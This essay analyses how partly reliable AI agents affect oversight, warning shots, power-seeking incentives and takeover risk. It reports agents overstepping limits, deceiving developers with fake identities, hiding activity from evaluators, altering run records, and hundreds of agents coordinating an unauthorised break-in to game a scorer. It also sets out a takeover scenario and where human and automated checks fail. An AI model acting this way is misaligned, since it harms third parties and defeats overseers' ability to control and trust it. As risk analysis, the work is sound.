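Harm may peak at a higher level of reliability than the number of undetected failures does. If people gave the most reliable agent ten times as many tasks, 80 failures would go undetected instead of 8. People might also give it access to more important systems, where each failure could do more damage.

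People learn from the failures they catch. Someone who counted only those would estimate the middle agent's failure rate at 1.4% instead of 2%, and the best agent's at 0.02% instead of 0.1%. The best agent has the fewest undetected failures, but its caught failures understate its true failure rate by the largest factor.

### How closely do people check coding agents?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but this doesn't show that they approve without looking, since most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The settings people choose are clearer evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that doesn't ask for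 permission.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Complacency would explain this decline, but so would tiredness or boredom. The testers also were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. An independent study of people working on their own projects would be stronger evidence.

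If the result holds in ordinary use, people already miss 86% of dangerous commands. That rate can't rise much, so as the agent fails less often, undetected failures would fall almost in proportion. Any peak in undetected failures may therefore already have passed for approvals of single commands.

People seem to examine plans more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though often this may be because they want something different, not because they found a mistake. But Bainbridge doubted that people could do even this kind of review well. She argued that when a computer makes decisions too quickly for a person to follow, the person can only judge at a higher level whether they are acceptable. She thought this too was impossible if the computer is there because human judgement isn't good enough. Reviewing a plan protects people only if the agent then follows it,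 so this kind of oversight depends on execution coherence.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval throughout about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing routine approval with closer attention to steps that look wrong, which works only for failures they can notice while watching.

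The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. If a check caught 89% of all failures at every level of reliability, the three agents in the table would have about 220, 22 and 1 undetected failures. The attentive people in the example catch more failures than this check would with the least reliable agent, but fewer with the other two. With the automated check, there is no longer a peak in undetected failures.

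Combining human and automated checks may help less than it seems. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the automated check missed. These are small numbers, but people and the automated check seem to miss the same things. Multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would make the combination look safer than it is.

### What happened to review when output doubled?

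People may also check AI work less because there is more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before accepting. Developers reached the goal after ten months, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

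| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the shares in the table also start from early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

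The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers did not seem to trust AI's code more than people's. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes were just as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. So the decline looks more like overload than complacency, which matters because adding reviewers would help with overload but might do little about complacency.

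The study's measures showed no collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only capture faults that someone noticed, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They studied one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and don't treat it as typical.

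Review has also become less common in some projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once. Even in early 2024, before agents were in use, only about half of their work was reviewed, so agents can't explain the whole difference from other contributors.

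Automated review doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on human reviewers. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. At least one company, StrongDM, has stopped trying to keep up and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

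None of these studies can show whether undetected failures are most common when agents are moderately reliable. Anthropic planted a known danger but didn't vary how reliable the agent was, while He and colleagues tracked code review over time without knowing how many faults the code contained. A better study would have the same people review the same kind of work from agents of different reliability, and keep their workload constant so that overload couldn't explain the result.

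The researchers would also need to count the failures nobody noticed. They could thoroughly re-examine a random sample of completed tasks, but at the rate in the table, they would have to examine about 12,500 of the best agent's tasks to find ten undetected failures. Planting known faults would take far fewer tasks, but they would have to do it sparingly. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

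### Do failures give enough warning?

Most of these failures are ordinary mistakes, which may keep people alert but provide little evidence about an agent's objectives. Carlsmith's warning shots are attempts by weak but strategically aware systems to gain power, such as by lying to people or getting access to resources without permission. He doesn't think GPT-3 giving false information would warn of the most worrying kinds of power-seeking.

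He expects warning shots because weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them. Developers can also try to provoke such behaviour in contained settings. But he gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough, besides the possibility that some developers ignore them.

A correction may change a system's behaviour without changing its objectives. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

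Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not they become better aligned. People could then mistakenly conclude that they had solved the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could be very short or never happen, because understanding the benefits of power may be closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught. Partial reliability helps oversight only if systems start seeking power before they learn to hide it.

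Developers do respond to visible failures. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its work after the security incidents of summer 2026, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The improvement didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had not found a lasting solution. But OpenAI held the model back, which shows that oversight before release can work. This fits Carlsmith's distinction between noticing a problem and solving it.

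A system may also try to hide evidence that would warn its overseers, as Mythos 5 did when it disguised its earlier activity during the UK AI Security Institute's test. The institute noticed the attempt, which then served as a warning, but a more skilled system might have left no sign of it.

Governments and other developers also can't act on a warning until it reaches them. Suppose a developer takes three months to report an incident, and agents' time horizons double every four months. By the time others hear of it, the newest agents can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4)) as they could at the time of the incident. A pause inside the company could still prevent a repeat there, but outsiders would be preparing for systems that are already out of date.

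Warning shots need not lower the overall estimate, because they are also evidence that developers have trouble controlling their systems' objectives. Suppose that, in the graded chain, they raise the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.5, while people's response to them cuts the probability of high-impact power-seeking by a fifth at every degree of agency. The two changes cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the total stays at 5.04%.

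How much a forecaster relies on warning shots should also depend on the degree of agency. If warnings prevented less power-seeking than expected, and its probability were 0.1 higher for weakly agentic systems, the total risk estimate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.57 points for the same change in highly agentic systems. Highly agentic systems are also the most able to avoid giving a warning, so frequent warnings from today's agents provide only limited reassurance about them.

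## Do partly reliable planners have reason to seek power?

Warning shots can happen only if agents try to gain power while people can still catch them. The usual reason to expect such attempts is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with so many goals that agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that this idea tends to run together:

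- Goal Realization: power would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Partial reliability is another reason an agent might not seek power, even if power would help with its goals. Seeking power is useful only if the agent can get it, and an agent that loses track of its scheme halfway gains no power and is worse off for trying.

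### Comparing the attempt with the alternative

Carlsmith now thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague. Showing that an AI has some incentive to seek power isn't enough. We have to compare its best "rogue" option with its best option that isn't rogue, much as an employee might compare hacking into her company's payment system with carrying on in her job. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists five factors in this choice:

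- Satisfaction (S) is how much the AI values the best alternative.
- Ambition (A) is how much it values the end state if it succeeds, setting aside how it got there.
- Inhibition (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- The chance of success (q) is the AI's own estimate.
- Failure aversion (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but he assumes that the AI weighs these factors roughly as an expected value. In a simple version, the attempt is rational if

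q(A − I) − (1 − q)F > S

which is the same as

q > (S + F) / (A − I + F)

Let A = 100, I = 10, F = 50 and S = 40. All figures in this section's worked examples are invented. The AI should then make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 64%. Suppose the plan has ten stages, all of which must succeed.

| Success rate per stage | Chance of completing the plan | Expected value of trying | Better than the alternative (40)? |
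|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 77 | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | 34 | No |
| 90% | 35% | −1 | No |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of stages could be very useful at ordinary work and still have no good reason to try this plan.

A partly reliable planner might have good reason to make a smaller attempt to gain power. Carlsmith's framework also covers moderate kinds of power-seeking, such as interfering with shutdown or deceiving people. Suppose an agent could take extra computing power without permission in two stages, and that success is worth 60, the inhibition subtracts 5 and failure subtracts 10. Even with a 90% chance of success at each stage, the attempt is worth about 43, slightly more than the alternative. So as reliability falls, large attempts should stop being rational before small ones do.

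Unreliability can also make sticking to the rules less rewarding, because the agent may find its assigned task too hard. When S falls from 40 to 10, the required chance of success on the ten-stage plan falls from 64% to 43%, and the agent with a 95% success rate per stage should now try it. A more capable agent that could do the assigned task would have less reason to try the plan.

People can change the other quantities too. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do and what happens if it tries. Making failure twice as bad for the agent in the original example would raise the required chance of success from 64% to 74%. Such deterrence has the most effect on agents that are fairly likely to fail, so partial reliability and oversight reinforce each other.

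### What if the agent overrates itself?

The framework assumes that an agent's estimate of its own chances is reasonably accurate. The agent uses this estimate to decide whether to try a plan, but its success depends on its real ability. An agent with a 35% chance of success that believes it has a 70% chance will expect the plan to be worth 48 and try it, although the plan's true expected value is about −1.

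Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because agents that overestimate their chances of seizing power are more likely to try. Suppose three agents each have a 35% chance of success, and they estimate it at 10%, 35% and 70%. Only the third is confident enough to make an attempt. Attempts therefore fail more often than the agents making them expect. A forecaster who thinks overconfidence is common should raise the probability of attempts, and of warning shots, by more than the probability of a successful attempt.

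Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated than earlier ones, which suggests that overconfidence may be becoming less common. But an agent planning to deceive its developers for the first time would have much less experience to help it judge its chances than it has with ordinary tasks.

### How much of the argument assumes an easy takeover?

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk avoids most of these trade-offs by imagining an AI that could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. Such an AI is almost certain to succeed, so it has almost no reason to worry about failure. It can also choose a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. It then only needs to value the result of a takeover slightly more than the best alternative.

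In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. He imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the week with their family. If world domination required a month away from home, they would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

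The classic argument that AIs would seek power assumes that takeover would be easy for them. It would be far from easy for a partly reliable planner, so the argument is little help in predicting what such a planner would do. Carlsmith finds it unclear whether incentives will favour going rogue even for superintelligent agents, though he considers it worryingly plausible that one of them could gain an overwhelming advantage. A forecaster who thinks highly agentic systems are likely to seek power because they could take over easily shouldn't apply that reasoning to moderately agentic ones.

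### Do the power-seeking theorems cover imperfect agents?

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. No real agent acts optimally, so this result doesn't directly apply to partial planners. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to a much wider class of decision rules.

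The paper illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. He chooses the outcome he values most. If he values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, he chooses death. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, two lead to death and four to survival.

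Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" if a rearrangement of its settings makes it choose from the larger set of outcomes whenever the original settings made it choose from the smaller one. If there are n such rearrangements for every setting, and they all produce different settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Staying alive counts as seeking power because it leaves more outcomes within reach.

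The rule doesn't have to maximise anything. One that picks randomly among the three outcomes also qualifies, since it survives two thirds of the time whatever the settings. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses the ghost doesn't qualify. The random rule favours survival only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A rule can therefore count as "seeking power" here without any tendency to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

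An agent following the random rule must still be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their result therefore doesn't require good choices, but this example still requires competent execution.

Their other main example, the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows why competence matters. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns from rewards, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards for collecting items can make the player leave. A better algorithm might train a player that can reach both a key in the first room and a sword in another. That player stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves to get the sword if we swap the two rewards.

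In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive training methods would generally be more retargetable. They thought agents at the time were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complex series of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. On their view, an agent's incompetence protects people only until the agent can reach the options that power would give it.

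### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He focuses mainly on the 2021 theorem, which concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could value its options, as people do, without being willing to disempower humanity to preserve them. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, in what they call speculation, that advanced agents trained by reward will learn goals that lead them to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes far beyond what they proved.

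He also objects that the theorems count possible reward functions regardless of which ones designers would choose. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts, most arrangements would favour one of the harmful ones, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, yet cars usually work. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives as dependably as engineers assemble cars.

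The count also depends on how someone describes the options. The theorem predicts that agents will tend to avoid shutdown partly because it treats shutdown as a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might see that all these states are much the same, but then counting states doesn't predict its behaviour. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

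This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. Pac-Man survives in four of the six arrangements, but that doesn't give him a 67% chance of surviving, and a similar count can't determine our credence in Power-Seeking at any degree of agency. But the objection doesn't show that agents won't seek power. If alignment is difficult, designers may fail to choose the rewards or motives they want, though that claim needs a separate argument.

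Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat AI as a "wise fool", clever enough to disempower humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons not to. A partly reliable agent could have a similar mix of abilities, for example if it were excellent at hacking but poor at judging what its users would accept. It is easier to imagine such an agent breaking into a computer system without permission than running a long campaign against human opposition.

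### Are AI errors systematic or random?

Carlsmith's framework and Thorstad's objections both concern what an agent would choose. An agent might also behave too randomly to pursue any goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that first appeared in January 2026, tried to measure how much of AI models' error is of this kind. They split it as follows:

error = bias² + variance

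Bias is the systematic part and variance the random part. If a model answers the same question 30 times and gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. If its answers change from one run to the next, some of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

They gave models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes, such as a wish to avoid being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in several sizes. In most experiments each model answered each question at least 30 times.

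Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Such questions tend to be harder, but that can't fully explain the result, because when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question or bug, the runs with more reasoning or more actions were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed constant or rose with size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

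Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But random error can become a larger share of a model's total error even as the amount of it falls, so a rising share doesn't necessarily make the Power-Seeking premise less likely. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.04 and 0.06. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the large model makes less of both random and systematic error.

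The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this objection and adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also disputes the evidence on size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The post argues that the small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, rather than because they had the wrong objective.

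One of the researchers replied in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested that consistency of errors across samples would be a more precise name. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, still expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right about those trends, but the tasks in the study had correct answers that the models were trying to give. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks involved little "reward misspecification", which means training a model towards the wrong objective, and they worry that errors of that kind could come to dominate as the others shrink. Their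 results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that has learned the wrong objective and pursues it competently.

### Does randomness prevent attempts or make them harder to predict?

Random error within a run makes a long plan less likely to succeed, so a well-calibrated agent has less reason to start one. Variation between runs does not always have this effect, because an agent might seek power in only a few runs but plan coherently in each of those. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares the outcomes of separate runs, so such an agent could look incoherent by the paper's measure.

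Suppose an agent tries to gain unauthorised access in 0.1% of its runs, at random, and people run it 10,000 times. We should expect about ten attempts, and at least one is almost certain. A developer who tested the agent 500 times beforehand would have had a 61% chance of seeing no attempts (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The randomness makes it hard to predict which runs will include an attempt, but does little to prevent attempts across many runs.

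If an agent's goals vary between sessions, the danger from long schemes should fall much more than the danger from short ones. Suppose a scheme takes ten sessions, and the agent has a 50% chance of resuming it in each of the nine sessions after the first. An attempt would reach the last session only about 0.2% of the time (0.5⁹), and ten attempts would give about a 2% chance that at least one does. If every run instead had the same misaligned objective, later sessions could continue what earlier ones began, and copies of the agent would have a reason to help each other.

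So a forecaster should lower the probability of high-impact power-seeking for agents whose aims vary at random, but should lower the probability of small attempts much less. Error-incoherence can't be used to estimate the size of either adjustment, because it doesn't measure how long an agent keeps the same aim.

### What AISI's simulations add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured behaviour closer to power-seeking. It ran a simulated security test to see whether models would carry out unauthorised supply chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and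 used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. In Carlsmith's terms, Astra seems to have had an easily satisfied inhibition about acting without permission.

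The rates reflect both willingness to attack and ability to complete an attack. If Astra and Sol had each attempted attacks in 35% of runs, and Astra had completed 83% of its attempts and Sol 18%, the rates would have been close to the observed ones. Ability may not fully explain the difference, though, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models.

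Astra is the more capable attacker. In a later AISI test (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026), agents had to take control of part of a well-protected simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours, and Sol failed every time. So in this pair, the agent that was better at carrying out a long attack also completed unrequested attacks more often. But two models from one company can't establish a general relationship, and these two differ in many ways besides reliability.

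OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra keeps to its restrictions better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Which model looks more likely to overstep therefore depends on the test, so neither set of rates is a general measure of willingness to overstep.

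Conditions in the simulation may have affected the rates as well. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block cyber-attacks, and it considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. An agent that notices this might attack more often than it would outside, because it thinks failure would have no real consequences, or less often, because it suspects people are testing its behaviour.

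An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of why agents do this. AISI was testing seven models over 122 runs on two simulated networks when an agent tried to deceive real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute's conclusion that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Some tasks were very hard, and mistakes in the set-up led agents to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed. This resembles the earlier example in which a poor alternative makes a rogue option more attractive. But this is only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

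These cases support a limited form of Goal Pursuit. Agents that are still far from fully reliable do sometimes seek unauthorised access and influence to complete a task. The cases don't show that the agents valued power beyond the task, or would have sought enough of it to threaten human control. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept its access after the task no longer required it, or gave up progress on the task to gain power it could use later.

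## Can partly reliable agents disempower people on a large scale?

A plan to take control from humanity would presumably be long, and today's agents do worst on long plans. An agent that succeeds at 95% of stages completes only 0.6% of hundred-stage plans. The two curves for Claude Mythos Preview gave it somewhere between a 0.1% and a 13% chance of finishing 160 hours of work, and that was mostly software work that nobody was trying to stop. How much protection this gives people depends on how long the plan has to be, and on what happens after it fails. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless the text gives a source.)

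### A trillion dollars of damage is not disempowerment

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires over $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. His fifth requires the power-seeking behind that damage to grow into permanent disempowerment. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the US about $16 trillion, yet Covid didn't bring the country anywhere near a permanent loss of human control.

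The trillion dollars is a combined total, so ten thousand incidents costing $100 million each would reach it, and none would need a very long plan. Disempowerment doesn't add up this way. If a thousand AI systems each control one company's servers for a week, people still run the world afterwards.

The running example has the same pattern. Multiplying the probabilities of its first three premises gives the risk of high-impact power-seeking, and multiplying all four gives the risk of disempowerment.

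| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 2% | 12.8% | 26.6% |
| Disempowerment | 0.1% | 2.56% | 13.3% |

Moderately agentic systems pose about half as much risk of the first outcome as highly agentic ones, but only about a fifth as much risk of the second.

Disempowerment also has to last. If AI systems seized power and people had a 2% chance of taking it back each year, people would have an 87% chance of doing so within a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Systems that make frequent mistakes would have trouble keeping power for that long, unless they first destroyed people's ability to resist. Human extinction is the exception, because it is permanent without further planning.

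Carlsmith gives several reasons why even very capable systems might fail to gain power if they sought it. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, especially if aligned AI systems are helping them. How much it can achieve by hacking depends on the defences of its time. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are hard to hide, and a factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars. Other misaligned systems might compete with it, though they might also cooperate.

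He also lists advantages that AI systems might have. Copies of a system may coordinate better than groups of people, and automated factories, vehicles and weapons would be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers. He concludes that success is far from certain, but that after a trillion dollars of damage "things are looking dire".

### Can agents keep trying until one succeeds?

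A low chance of success is much less reassuring if agents can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). AI companies run far more than 300 agents, so by this reasoning unreliability would only delay a disaster.

But a failed attempt can alert people, who may then shut the system down. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a failure ends the whole effort. Each attempt then has three possible results:

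- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and ends the effort, with probability (1 − p)r.
- It fails but leaves the agents free to try again, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r).

The third result returns the agents to where they started. If they can go on indefinitely, only the balance between the first two matters, and the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

| Chance of success per attempt | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.02 |
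|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |

If half of all failures end the effort, agents with a 1% chance of success per attempt get only about two attempts on average, which roughly doubles their chance. If one failure in fifty ends it, they average about 34 attempts. The effort is more likely than not to succeed when r, the share of failures that end it, is below p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success per attempt. For small p, this threshold is almost equal to p. Very unreliable agents are therefore likely to succeed only if almost none of their failures end the effort, while agents that succeed half the time have better than even odds even if most of their failures end it.

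The formula overstates the agents' chances by assuming that a success is final, since people may notice a successful attempt and reverse it. But it also treats every failure as equally visible, which understates the chances of a careful agent that starts with attempts that are hard to notice. People might miss many failures for the reasons given in the discussion of oversight, so r could be small even at a company that checks its agents' work.

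Repetition also helps less if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the plan can't work at all, perhaps because it depends on a weakness that doesn't exist, and a 5% chance that it works on one attempt in five. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is now only about 5%, because in most cases the agents are repeating a plan that can't work.

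What people and agents learn from each failure can matter even more. If the agents start with a 1% chance of success and people halve it after every failure, the total chance of success never rises above about 2%, however often the agents try. If the agents learn instead, and each failure raises their chance by one percentage point, they have a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 18% if their chance stayed at 1%.

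The argument from repetition is therefore correct only when people don't notice the failures and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. A forecaster who uses it should estimate r and say how the attempts depend on each other, rather than raise 0.99 to a large power.

### What 700 agents achieved together

There is one well-documented case of many agents pursuing an unauthorised project. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

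METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cyber-security test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, many of them while looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

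The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to get the answers, which they had worked out how to produce within hours. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never made this check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. This looks like an odd kind of partial agency, because the agents showed great technical skill and persistence but were acting on a mistaken belief.

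Each agent's unreliability mattered less because the agents worked together. They shared what they learned, so one agent's failed experiment could help the others. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks in order to get information for the group, and several ended their own runs this way. METR judges that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

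Sharing progress can make partly reliable agents much more likely to complete a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten stages and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. Working alone, it finishes the plan 0.1% of the time. If five agents each try the whole plan separately, there is a 0.5% chance that at least one finishes. But if all five attempt each stage, and one success is enough to move everyone on to the next, the chance is 73% ((1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰). This assumes that the agents fail independently, that nobody notices the failures, and that the agents can recognise a success, which is not easy for a group that was wrong about its main obstacle.

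The agents in July didn't act independently. Over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board quickly joined the attack once it was under way. Agents built on the same few models, reading the same messages, tend to make the same choices, and they can all adopt the same false belief. They also shared a weakness because they all depended on OpenAI to keep running them. A large share of the runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, and work on the attack dropped sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

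This falls far short of disempowerment. The agents were in one company's systems for about two days, were trying to get a better test score, and hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period. Nothing in the account shows that they valued power for anything beyond the test. But METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Most of the counts also come from AI models that sorted the messages and transcripts, and the investigators say those models are often unreliable.

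Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario she has in mind, agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would recruit newer, more capable models as the company developed them. The company would hand more and more of its work to these models, and governments and armies might come to depend on them too. The agents could then seize power by force.

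Cotra thought in August that agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. They would not want to take it without another jump in their ambition and willingness to deceive.

"More than 50% of the way" is a degree and, like the other degrees in the estimate, can't be used as a probability. The remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken, and they require people to keep supplying computing power. One reader listed possible ways to take over and thought most wouldn't be available within six months. Another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, which fits the motive METR found.

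Cotra's worry about warnings is harder to dismiss. The agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts, but in the cases METR saw they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. In the formula, r might be much lower for the next group of agents even if they were no better at the attack itself.

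### A network attack with nobody defending

The Hugging Face case shows what a large group of agents can do, but it doesn't include a success rate. AISI has measured one for single agents on a long attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring a simulated company network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

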